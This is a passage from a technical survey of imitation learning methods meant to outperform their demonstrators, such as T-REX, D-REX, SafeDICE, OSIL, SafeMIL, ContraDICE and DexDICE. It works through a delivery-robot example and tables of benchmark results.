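| Tilted by punctuality alone (1, 0, 1) | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.123 | 0.19 |

Matching the tilted target under the reverse KL is the same as maximising

Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) − KL(ρ‖p*)

so the learner pursues the reward and pays for each departure from the demonstrators. Multiplying r by a larger number makes the departure cheaper by comparison.

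The punctuality reward gives 0 to a late run and 1 to any other, including one that ends early in a collision. Tilting by it raises collisions from 10% to 12.3%, although it never ranks a collision above an on-time run. This happens because the probability lost by late runs goes to the other two outcomes in proportion to how common they already were. In general, a slight tilt changes the average true reward in proportion to the covariance, over the demonstrations, between the true reward and the reward used for tilting. For the punctuality reward this covariance is −0.075, so the average falls. If the two rewards are the same, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so the average can't fall.

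### Learning a reward from a ranking

Demonstrations alone don't show which outcomes are better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) add this information by ranking the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), has three steps.

1. Rank the recorded trajectories from worst to best.
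2. Train a network that gives each state a reward, so that better trajectories have higher totals.
3. Train a policy on the learned reward by reinforcement learning.

Write R(τ) for the sum of the network's rewards along trajectory τ. If trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, the loss for the pair is

−log [ exp R(τⱼ) / ( exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ) ) ]

Under Bradley-Terry, a standard model of comparisons, the fraction is the probability that someone prefers j to i. If the network gives j a total of 2 and i a total of 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the totals swapped, the loss is 1.31.

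T-REX learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning learns one that makes the demonstrations look close to optimal. A reward learned from the ranking can give even higher scores to behavior that is better than the best demonstration. For example, if the demonstrations show a robot walking and each higher-ranked one is faster, a reward that increases with speed fits the ranking, and it may keep increasing at speeds no demonstrator reached.

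Twelve trajectories give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues trained on thousands of pairs of short excerpts. For video games, they chose an excerpt from the better run that started no earlier in the game than the excerpt from the worse run. This encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses, but it also assumes that later parts of a game are better than earlier ones.

A ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not always the gaps between them. Suppose someone ranks the delivery robot's runs correctly, and the network learns rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for on time, late and collision. These fit the ranking as well as the true values do. The robot can take a fast route, which is on time in 90% of runs and ends in a collision in 10%, or a slow route that is always late but safe. Under the learned reward, the fast route is worth 0.9 and the slow one 0.5, so the robot takes the fast one.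 Under the true values, the fast route is worth only 0.4. T-REX's last step makes such errors more serious because it maximises the learned reward without a KL term to keep the policy near the demonstrations.

### T-REX on simulated bodies and video games

Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from agents in the early stages of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and ranked the demonstrations by true reward. On HalfCheetah, the best of nine poor demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, while the T-REX learner covered 46.9 by crawling like its demonstrators, but faster. With 24 demonstrations, the best covered 89.9 and the learner 143.4, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1. On Hopper, the best of nine demonstrations covered 3.7 and the learner 15.1, close to the 15.9 reached by an agent trained on the true reward.

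The learner failed on Ant. It covered only 7.3, while the best of the 40 demonstrations covered 54.6, because the learned reward followed the true one less closely.

Some of the gain on Hopper may not come from the ranking. GAIL, which used no ranking, covered a distance of 8.1 after training on the same nine demonstrations, more than twice the distance of the best one. This may be due to its built-in bias toward long episodes, described in an earlier section, since a robot that stays upright longer also travels further.

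The other tests used eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network, so its output could depend only on the rest of the screen. They also repeated the test with rankings by paid workers, who watched two videos at a time and picked the better player. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer. The table gives the best of three training runs.

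| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

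T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games with the true ranking and on five with the workers' ranking. Space Invaders gives some evidence that the reward extrapolated, since the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstrator had achieved.

T-REX's largest gain was on Q\*bert, but this is weak evidence for extrapolation. The learned reward predicted scores poorly for that game, and the policy scored highly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that it could repeat indefinitely and that no demonstration contained. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored nothing on Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and fighting enemies.

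T-REX also did badly on maze games when the demonstrators were human novices. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. It beat the best novice by a wide margin on Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 against 4,210 on Video Pinball. The demonstrations were again ranked by true score, which gave T-REX extra information.

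Demonstrations can be easy to rank if the demonstrator improves with practice. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations for the simulated bodies by when the agent produced them during training, and most results were about as good as with the true ranking. Ranking by time would fail with an experienced operator who gets tired or careless over the day.

### Making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which removes the need for anyone to rank demonstrations. D-REX clones the demonstrators, then runs the clone with different amounts of noise, replacing a fraction ε of its actions with random ones. It ranks each run above all noisier runs and passes the ranking to T-REX.

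Suppose the clone has many actions to choose from and picks the best one 80% of the time. It errs in 20% of steps with no noise, about 60% with ε = 0.5, and nearly all with ε = 1. Ranking the runs by noise is therefore correct as long as the clone is clearly better than random and each extra random action makes the run worse. Brown and colleagues tested seven Atari games and two simulated bodies, and found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

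The learned reward favours whatever noise makes rarer. If random actions make the delivery robot collide more often, D-REX can learn that collisions are bad, even though its demonstrators collided in 10% of runs. But it may also strengthen a consistent bad habit. The operators who always wait ten seconds at a junction produce a clone that also waits there. If random actions move the robot on sooner, waiting becomes rarer with noise, and D-REX will reward it.

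*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the related criticism that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. It also points out that D-REX treats all demonstrators as equally skilled. The paper's method instead infers their different skill levels from the data, without a human ranking.

For each Atari game, D-REX started from ten demonstrations by a half-trained agent and generated 100 noisy runs. The last column of the table gives results for an agent that had no demonstrations and earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive.

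| Game | Demonstrators' average | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 35 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 86 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every game except Pong. But an agent rewarded only for staying alive also did so on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so D-REX's gains there are weaker evidence of how well it inferred the demonstrators' aims. D-REX's reward also favours survival, because a final scaling step puts it between 0 and 1, which makes it always positive on these games. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can stay alive indefinitely there by doing nothing, and the agent rewarded for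 survival scored almost no points.

On the two simulated bodies, D-REX had a single demonstration. On HalfCheetah it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. On Hopper it scored 2,072, compared with a best demonstrated score of 1,168, but results varied widely and GAIL scored higher, at 2,700. As with T-REX, these figures come from the best of three training runs, which a designer could identify only with the true reward.

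D-REX also needed some knowledge of the games. Brown and colleagues found that the agent would sometimes sit at the start screen and collect small rewards indefinitely. They prevented this by adding four runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. They concede that doing nothing may be the best choice in extremely risky situations. For a robot on the edge of a staircase, the added runs would wrongly lower the reward for staying still.

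Brown and colleagues also compared worst runs, since a higher average can hide occasional very bad runs. D-REX's worst run was better than the demonstrators' worst on six of the seven games. On Breakout, for example, it scored 62 against their 17. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost a game 21 to 0.

### When a learned reward is good enough

In the same work, Brown and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees a better learner. Let J be the expected discounted total of the true reward. The learner outperforms the demonstrators if

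J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrators) > Δ + 2e / (1 − γ)

The largest error of the learned reward in any state is e. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. Δ is the largest difference, for any feature, between the learner's discounted total and the optimal policy's. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrators must fall short of the optimum by more than 2 + Δ.

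The better the demonstrators are, the more accurate the learned reward must be to satisfy the condition. The error e is also a maximum over all states, including those that no demonstration reached, where the network has the least data to learn from. No one can check the condition without knowing the true reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may still outperform the demonstrators when it fails.

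Rankings help because they rule out wrong rewards. If a demonstrator always takes action a, a reward that treats b and c as equally bad is consistent with that choice, even if b is harmless and c is disastrous. A comparison between b and c rules out that reward. Under simplifying assumptions, each randomly chosen comparison halves the set of remaining wrong rewards, so ten comparisons eliminate 99.9% of them. D-REX compares runs of a single clone that differ only in the amount of noise added, so its comparisons aren't random in this sense.

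Several rewards can usually still explain the demonstrations, so Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) train the policy to hedge across them instead of committing to one. In the two-route example, a learner that also considered a reward of −5 for collisions would have a reason to take the slow route.

### Beating demonstrations on every cost

*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) avoids rankings by listing quantities, such as time and energy, of which less is always better. If the learner's run scores no higher than a demonstration on any of these quantities, it Pareto dominates that demonstration and is at least as good under every non-negative weighting of them. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how the demonstrator weighted the quantities, and the weighting can differ from one demonstration to the next.

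Dominating every demonstration is often impossible, so the method minimises how far the learner falls short. This is the subdominance,

Σₖ max( 0, aₖ (cₖ(learner) − cₖ(demonstrator)) + 1 )

where cₖ is the kth cost and aₖ sets how sensitive the measure is to it. The added 1 is a margin, which makes the learner aim to be clearly better, so that it has a good chance of beating new demonstrations too. Suppose the delivery robot takes 90 seconds and 25 units of battery, and both aₖ are 0.1. Against a demonstration with 100 seconds and 20 units, time contributes 0 and battery 1.5. Against a poor one with 200 seconds and 60 units, both contribute 0. Poor demonstrations therefore drop out by themselves, whereas distribution matching would count the slow run as much as any other.

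The difference from matching is easiest to see without the margin. Write dₖ for the learner's cost minus the demonstrator's. Then

Σₖ aₖ |dₖ| = −Σₖ aₖ dₖ + 2 Σₖ aₖ max(0, dₖ)

The left-hand side is a distance between the two runs, and minimising it would make the learner match the demonstrator's costs. The first term on the right is the amount by which the learner's total cost is lower than the demonstrator's, so matching penalises the learner for doing better. Ziebart and colleagues remove that term and keep the subdominance.

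The method was tested on demonstrations from 20 people, who each completed 300 tasks moving a computer cursor to a target. The costs were based on position, speed and acceleration. The learned movements dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Removing slow recordings from the training data raised the maximum entropy result to at most 72%.

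In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) train a policy directly to reduce the subdominance. They also test T-REX independently, with mixed results. On HalfCheetah, where the demonstrations averaged 686, T-REX scored 1,017 and a version that used the listed costs scored 1,535. On Walker, where the demonstrations averaged 891, T-REX scored 20 and the cost-based version scored 90, while versions of Shah and colleagues' own method scored between 1,446 and 2,592. On Hopper, the cost-based version of T-REX did best of all methods.

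T-REX also showed how a narrow reward can distort behaviour. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it kept the pole up almost perfectly, scoring 199 out of 200, but moved the cart from side to side far more than the demonstrators did. The score doesn't measure that motion, but the demonstrators might well have objected to it.

In a test using recordings of people landing a simulated spacecraft, the human demonstrations scored 173 on average. Only one of the five versions of Shah and colleagues' method beat that average, narrowly, with a score of 193. The other four scored between −487 and 6. Cloning scored −75, GAIL −254 and T-REX −569.

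### Where improvement comes from

A learner can outperform its demonstrators by sharpening the target distribution, tilting it towards a reward, or doing better on variables that the target leaves out.

Sharpening makes common behaviour more common. Retraining the delivery robot on f-IRL's reward at half the temperature did this, cutting its collisions to 2% and raising the average value from 0.25 to 0.77. Sharpening is the same as tilting with log p* as the reward, so the designer needs no information beyond the recordings. A mode-seeking learner under the reverse KL can have a similar effect. Sharpening helps only if the demonstrators' mistakes are rarer than their good actions. In their D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues note that a clone may slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly random. This is probably why cloning scored 1,283 on HalfCheetah in Shah and colleagues'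 tests, nearly twice the demonstrations' average. But sharpening can't produce an action better than the most common one, and it makes common faults more frequent.

Tilting can make rare behaviour common, but it needs information about value, such as a reward, a ranking or a list of costs. This information may leave something out, as the punctuality reward leaves out collisions. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025) instead add a curiosity reward for exploring states that deviate from the demonstrations. They report beyond-expert scores on Atari and MuJoCo tasks with fewer demonstrations than earlier work. Seeking novelty helps in a video game, where a new screen often means progress, but it would also lead a delivery robot to the stairs. DexDICE, covered in a later section, reduces this kind of risk by choosing frequencies only within a safe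 support.

A learner can also match the target exactly and still improve on the demonstrators in effort or another unmatched variable. Suppose the operators' jerky driving uses battery worth 0.2 per run and the learner's smoother driving uses 0.1. With identical outcomes, the average value net of battery rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The total variation cap doesn't limit this gain, because it covers only the matched variables. The designer has to know that less battery use is better and build this into training. Brown and colleagues did something similar with T-REX on the simulated bodies by adding a motor-use penalty to the learned reward. They found that the penalty alone didn't make the robot move forward. Without a target or a reward for the task, the robot may use the least battery by standing still. Even with one, saving battery can worsen another unmatched variable, for example if the robot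 no longer stops to close doors.

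## Learning from recordings of unsafe behaviour: SafeDICE and OSIL

Sometimes a designer has recordings of what a learner should avoid. Car companies keep data from crashes, for example, and chatbot users report toxic replies. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies how to use such non-preferred demonstrations when the learner can't practise. The designer starts with a large pool of runs that accomplish the task but may be unsafe, and a much smaller set marked as unsafe. Neither set includes rewards or safety scores.

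A learner that matches the pool reproduces the pool's proportion of violations. In Jang and colleagues' tests, policies cloned from the pool broke the safety limit in 22% to 49% of runs.

Maximising KL(ρ‖n), where n is the distribution of the non-preferred runs, would push the learner away from those runs. But this divergence has no upper limit, and Jang and colleagues warn that maximising it makes training very unstable. A robot can also behave very differently from a reckless one without being useful, for instance by spinning on the spot.

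### Reweighting recordings

SafeDICE belongs to a family of methods named after distribution correction estimation (DICE). They give each recorded state-action pair a weight

w(s, a) = d(s, a) / q(s, a)

where q is the pool's occupancy measure and d is the one the learner should have. (DICE papers usually call an occupancy measure a stationary distribution.) A pair with weight 2 counts double, and a pair with weight 0 drops out. The first of these methods, DualDICE (2019), used the weights to estimate how well a policy would perform without running it. Later methods used them to train policies. Jang and colleagues note that some early versions were unstable on fixed recordings because they had to solve a maximisation inside a minimisation. Newer ones, including DemoDICE from an earlier section, solve for the weights directly.

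The weights must give a distribution that some policy could produce. Suppose half of the robot's pooled runs turn left at a junction into an empty corridor, and half turn right past a staircase. If a designer gave zero weight to the time steps beside the stairs but left the right turns at full weight, no policy could produce the resulting distribution, because a robot that turns right has to pass the stairs. The distribution would violate the balance equation from the first section.

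DICE methods enforce this balance with a number ν(s) for each state, known as a Lagrange multiplier. To find the distribution closest to a target p* in reverse KL, they set

w(s, a) = exp( log( p*(s, a) / q(s, a) ) + γ ν(s′) − ν(s) − 1 )

where ν(s′) is averaged over the possible next states. As in DemoDICE, the first term acts as a reward, and ν estimates how much of it lies ahead. The steps beside the stairs have a low reward, which lowers ν there and therefore the weight on the right turn. Finding ν is a single convex minimisation, with no adversary. The learner then clones the recorded actions, each with its weight.

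### Subtracting the unsafe part

SafeDICE gets its target by subtraction. Jang and colleagues assume that the pool is a mixture in which a share α of the behaviour follows the non-preferred distribution n and the rest follows a preferred one:

q(s, a) = (1 − α) p_pref(s, a) + α n(s, a)

Solving for the preferred part gives the target

p_pref(s, a) = ( q(s, a) − α n(s, a) ) / (1 − α)

No one knows α in advance, and the result depends on it. The table applies the formula to the delivery robot.

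| Distribution | On time | Late | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Non-preferred runs | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Target if α = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.067 |
| Target if α = 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |

Assuming a share of 0.1 leaves collisions in 6.7% of runs, whereas a share of 0.25 removes them. Any larger share would make the probability of a collision negative. Subtraction removes whatever is typical of the non-preferred runs. The reckless operators were rarely late, so late runs become more common in both targets.

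SafeDICE sets α to the smallest value of q(s, a)/n(s, a) over all pairs, which is the largest share that leaves no negative probabilities. Here the ratios are 1.2, 3 and 0.25, so α is 0.25. In practice, SafeDICE gets the ratios from a discriminator trained to separate the non-preferred runs from the pool. The designer does not have to tune α, which matters when trying a bad value could cause an accident.

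The rule can remove too much. If the true share in the example were 0.1, the preferred operators would collide in 6.7% of runs, but SafeDICE's target would still be zero. Jang and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the true and estimated preferred distributions is at most ε/(1 + ε), where ε is an upper limit on the smallest ratio of p_pref to n. Their proof contains a sign error, and the correct bound is ε. For example, if non-preferred runs always end in a collision and preferred runs do so 20% of the time, the rule removes every collision. The error is 0.2, but the published bound is only 0.17. The two bounds are nearly equal when ε is small. In this example, removing too much makes the learner safer than its preferred demonstrators, but the rule gives zero probability to whichever pair has the smallest ratio, even if that pair is harmless.

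SafeDICE can also remove too little unsafe behaviour. Suppose 10% of the non-preferred runs end with the robot falling down the stairs and 30% end in a collision, while in the pool 0.1% of runs end in such a fall and 9.9% in a collision. The ratio for falls is 0.01, so SafeDICE sets α to 0.01, and 9.7% of the target's runs still end in a collision. One kind of accident that is rare in the pool can keep the method from removing the others. This can't happen if the pool's unsafe runs resemble the non-preferred ones, as the mixture formula assumes. But crash reports may well over-represent the most dramatic accidents.

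### What SafeDICE achieved

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks. Three were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and walking on four, with limits on the cart's position or the speed of the robot's joints. In the other two, from the Safety Gym benchmark, a robot must reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous areas. All the demonstrators were trained agents, some trained with a penalty or limit on safety violations and some without. Each pool had 2,000 to 5,000 runs, and the non-preferred sets had 10 to 80.

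The table shows the average cost per run. The baselines include a version of Xu and colleagues' discriminator-weighted cloning, adapted to learn from non-preferred runs. The last column shows COptiDICE, which also received the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Preferred demonstrators | Cloning the pool | Weighted cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 184 | 190 | 155 | 98 |
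| Walker | 56 | 152 | 106 | 69 | 78 |
| Quadruped | 97 | 178 | 167 | 148 | 130 |
| Goal | 14 | 51 | 48 | 39 | 49 |
| Button | 12 | 98 | 96 | 71 | 111 |

SafeDICE had a lower average cost than every baseline that did not use cost labels, including a preference-based method and one that combines models of good and bad behaviour. On Walker, violations fell from 22% of runs to almost none. But a perfect subtraction would lower the cost to the preferred demonstrators' level. SafeDICE closed 87% of the gap between cloning's cost and that level on Walker, but only 26% to 37% on the other four tasks.

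Its returns stayed within about two points of those of cloning on every task except Button, where the normalised return fell from 89 to 71. On Button, the preferred demonstrators earned less than half as much as the non-preferred ones, so a learner that imitates the preferred demonstrators should earn less too.

On Cartpole, the worst 10% of SafeDICE's runs had about the same cost as the baselines' worst 10%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to starting positions that make a violation unavoidable, but that can't be the main reason, because COptiDICE cut the cost of its worst runs from around 400 to 184.

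Two further tests support the design. SafeDICE performed worse on Walker when Jang and colleagues dropped the balance equation or withheld the non-preferred runs. It still outperformed the baselines when they changed the ratio of preferred to non-preferred runs in the pool from 1:4 to 4:1.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) object in *UNIQ* that SafeDICE depends on the quality of the pool, since what remains after subtracting the undesirable behaviour may not be worth imitating. They return to maximising the distance from that behaviour. Their method learns a reward that is low on undesirable state-action pairs and high elsewhere, and a penalty on the reward function determines how the distance is measured. They report better results than SafeDICE's on similar tasks. However, UNIQ also trains its final policy by weighted cloning of recorded actions, so a poor pool still limits what the learner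 can do.

### OSIL's learned cost

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (*OSIL*, 2026) object that real runs don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe. A driver may keep a safe distance, follow a little too closely, or almost touch the car in front. Suppose the delivery robot passes people at one metre in half of the pooled runs, at 40 centimetres in 30% and at 10 centimetres in 20%. Suppose also that all the non-preferred runs show passes at 10 centimetres. Subtraction then removes the closest passes but raises the share at 40 centimetres from 30% to 37.5%, because it treats those passes as no worse than passes at one metre.

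OSIL instead learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair. It compares five-step segments, one from a non-preferred run and one from the pool, and trains a network to give the non-preferred segment the higher total cost. The loss is the Bradley-Terry formula that T-REX uses for rankings. Some comparisons are wrong, since the pool contains dangerous segments too, but the non-preferred segment is worse on average. A second loss trains the network to give state-action pairs from the same segment similar internal representations.

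These comparisons alone don't show that a pass at 40 centimetres is worse than one at a metre. If neither appears in the non-preferred runs, training pushes both costs down. The 40-centimetre pass gets an intermediate cost only if the network treats it as similar to the closest passes, or if the non-preferred runs also include passes at about that distance. In practice, the learned costs of whole runs tracked the true costs well on three of six tasks and partly on the other three.

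The policy comes from a constrained problem, which is to imitate the pool as closely as possible while keeping the expected long-term cost below a threshold. Burnwal and colleagues justify the imitation part by assuming that every run in the pool earns a high reward. A policy whose action probabilities stay close to the pool's then can't earn much less. They solve the problem by minimising

−E[ log π(a | s) ] + λ E[ Q(s₀, π(s₀)) ]

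The first term is behavioural cloning. In the second, Q is a network's estimate of the total cost that follows the policy's action in a starting state s₀. The weight λ rises when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones and falls when they have a lower one. OSIL resembles BC-SAC, the driving method that adds a hand-written collision penalty to cloning, but OSIL learns its penalty from recordings.

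This final objective doesn't include the threshold, so nothing keeps the cost below a chosen limit. Results also depend on a base value for λ, which Burnwal and colleagues set to 0.01 for some tasks and 0.005 for others. A designer without a cost measure would find it hard to choose this value. SafeDICE only reweights recorded actions, whereas OSIL's policy can move towards an unrecorded action if the cost network wrongly assigns it a low cost. OSIL's cloning term limits this risk.

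### The claimed factor of 2.8

Burnwal and colleagues used six tasks from a public dataset collection for offline safe reinforcement learning. In three, a simulated body has to run or swim as fast as possible below a speed limit. In the other three, a simple robot circles an area, reaches goals or presses buttons while avoiding boundaries or obstacles. The pool contained every run that earned more than half of the maximum reward, regardless of its cost. The non-preferred set had 50 such runs from the 30% with the highest cost. On the Walker task, the average cost was 125 in the pool and 616 in the non-preferred set.

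The baselines were cloning, discriminator-weighted cloning, a T-REX-style method that prefers pooled runs to non-preferred ones, and SafeDICE. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL kept returns high, came close to the safety of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and outperformed the best baseline by a factor of nearly 2.8 across the six tasks.

That factor probably compares excess costs, because the paper normalises cost so that the policy trained with full information scores zero. If that policy had a cost of 20, the best baseline 48 and OSIL 30, the excess costs would differ by a factor of 2.8, but the costs themselves by a factor of only 1.6.

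When Burnwal and colleagues gave OSIL the true costs instead of learned ones, the results hardly changed on the three speed tasks. The true costs helped on the circling task, and on the other two tasks the learned costs led to safer policies with lower returns. The cost model therefore seems good enough for these tasks, and most of OSIL's remaining error probably comes from other sources.

SafeDICE performed about as well as plain cloning on most of the tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that runs are either safe or unsafe, but their earlier experiment suggests that the assumption can't be the whole explanation.

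### Comparing bags of runs

The earlier experiment comes from *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), which also learns a cost but compares groups of segments, called bags, instead of single segments. If half of the pool is safe, half of the single comparisons are between two unsafe runs and give the network no useful information. A bag of eight pooled runs contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, so its average cost should usually be lower than that of a non-preferred bag. The experiments used bags of 128 segments. The learner then clones the pooled runs, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially as its predicted cost rises.

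The six tasks were the same as OSIL's, but the pools contained only runs from the safest and highest-cost quarters, so they met SafeDICE's assumption. The table shows average cost above that of COptiDICE, which was again trained with the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Cloning | T-REX-style | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
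| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

Even with a clean split, SafeDICE was clearly safer than cloning on only two tasks, Walker and Circle. One possible cause is its rule for α, which depends on a single extreme output of the discriminator. The set-up may also have contributed, because these pools had 200 runs instead of thousands, and Burnwal and colleagues trained the discriminator with a much lower learning rate than Jang and colleagues used and a gradient penalty 100 times as strong.

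SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, with returns close to cloning's on the three speed tasks. The paper summarises its advantage over the best baseline as a median factor of 3.7. The six individual factors range from 0.12 on Circle, where the T-REX-style method was far safer, to 29.9 on Ant. On Button, every method had a lower cost than the reference, so the factor there is a ratio of two negative numbers and means little.

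OSIL's published comparison doesn't include SafeMIL. The two papers also use different pools and reference policies, so their factors of 2.8 and 3.7 don't show which method is safer.

### Good and bad demonstrations together

A designer may have a few expert demonstrations as well as bad ones. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine them in a method called ContraDICE, which minimises

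KL(ρ‖g) − β KL(ρ‖b)

where g is the distribution of good behaviour and b that of bad behaviour. The second divergence is unbounded, but Hoang and colleagues prove that the whole expression is convex as long as β is at most 1. For β below 1, if every distribution were reachable, the optimum would be proportional to

g(x) · ( g(x) / b(x) )^(β/(1−β))

This target is the good distribution, weighted towards outcomes that are more common in good runs than in bad ones. If the good runs come from an earlier section's good operators (80% on time, 18% late and 2% in a collision) and the bad runs are this section's non-preferred runs, the target at β = 0.5 has only 0.06% collisions, so the learner can be safer than its best demonstrators.

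Division also magnifies behaviour that is rare in the bad recordings. Suppose 1% of the good runs, taken from the on-time ones, leave the parcel at the wrong desk, but only 0.01% of the bad runs do. The target then has wrong deliveries in about 39% of runs. A real classifier gives smoother ratios, and ContraDICE replaces part of its objective with a gentler approximation, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

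Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 data sets for simulated bodies, hands and a kitchen robot. Each had one good run, ten bad ones and a mixed pool. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 without the bad runs and 19.5 for SafeDICE. The comparison with SafeDICE favours ContraDICE because SafeDICE isn't designed to use the good run. The bad runs were only weak or random performances, and the tests measured skill, not safety cost. The result therefore supports learning from contrasts but doesn't show that the learner avoids danger.

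### Dangers missing from the non-preferred set

If a danger occurs in the pool but not in the non-preferred runs, none of these methods receives a signal to avoid it. Subtraction makes the danger more common, because everything not subtracted grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). If 3% of the robot's pooled runs clip someone's heel and no non-preferred run does, a share α of 0.25 raises the rate to 4%. A learned cost can also encourage the danger, since OSIL and SafeMIL train their networks to give low costs to whatever occurs only in the pool.

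In the OSIL paper, Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to avoid undesirable behaviours that are missing from the data. Consistent with this, safety on the circling task declined when they reduced the non-preferred set from 50 runs to 5. Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE in a small grid world with two unsafe routes, which were mixed in different proportions in the pool and the non-preferred set. SafeDICE avoided both routes, but both appeared among the non-preferred runs, so the test does not show whether it would avoid a route that was missing from them.

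Unskilled recordings are also a problem. When Burnwal and colleagues used non-preferred runs that were both dangerous and poor at the task, and added poor runs to the pool, none of the methods learned a safer policy. A run can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or heading in the wrong direction, and 50 recordings don't cover them all. This is a serious limit, because real accident data will often show behaviour that is both incompetent and dangerous. DexDICE, covered in the next section, instead learns from separate safe and skilled demonstrators.

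Suitable non-preferred runs are easy to choose in the benchmarks because the cost functions are known. In the OSIL and SafeMIL experiments, Burnwal and colleagues used the true cost to select the runs, removed the cost labels, and later judged the learner by the same cost, so the non-preferred runs contained the same danger that the test measured. A company that collects crash reports can't be sure its reports cover the dangers it wants to avoid, because people report only the accidents they notice. Burnwal and colleagues also tested labelling errors by replacing some non-preferred runs with ordinary ones from the pool. OSIL still beat the baselines with 20% of the set mislabelled, though its results got worse as the share rose to 50%. Those errors added harmless runs to the set but didn't remove every example of a particular danger.

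## Separating safety from skill: DexDICE

SafeDICE and OSIL can miss a danger that nobody marked as unsafe. A designer with recordings of careful behaviour can instead restrict the learner to what careful demonstrators did. But careful demonstrators are often slow, and it is hard to find people who are both careful and fast. *DexDICE*, by Seo, Shyn and colleagues, therefore uses one set of demonstrations that is safe but may be slow, and another that is skilled but may be unsafe. The learner matches the skilled distribution as closely as it can while staying inside the support of the safe one.

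Earlier methods also used two kinds of demonstrator. In *Safe CoR* (2024), the agent imitates the skilled demonstrator more while it is safe, and the safe demonstrator more when it struggles to meet a safety limit. The agent has to practise and needs reward and cost signals. RLLAB's *Our paper on safe imitation learning is accepted* describes SafeIL, which trains a separate discriminator on each set of demonstrations and had no violations on a physical robot called Jackal. DexDICE learns from fixed recordings alone, without rewards or costs. Because the sets are separate, the designer can replace the safe recordings when a safety rule changes and keep the skilled ones.

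### The optimisation problem

Write p_skill and p_safe for the occupancy measures of the two demonstrators. DexDICE looks for the distribution ρ that minimises

KL(ρ‖p_skill)

under two constraints. The first is that ρ(s, a) = 0 wherever p_safe(s, a) = 0, so the learner may take an action in a state only if the safe demonstrator sometimes does so too. The second is the balance equation, which ensures that some policy can produce ρ.

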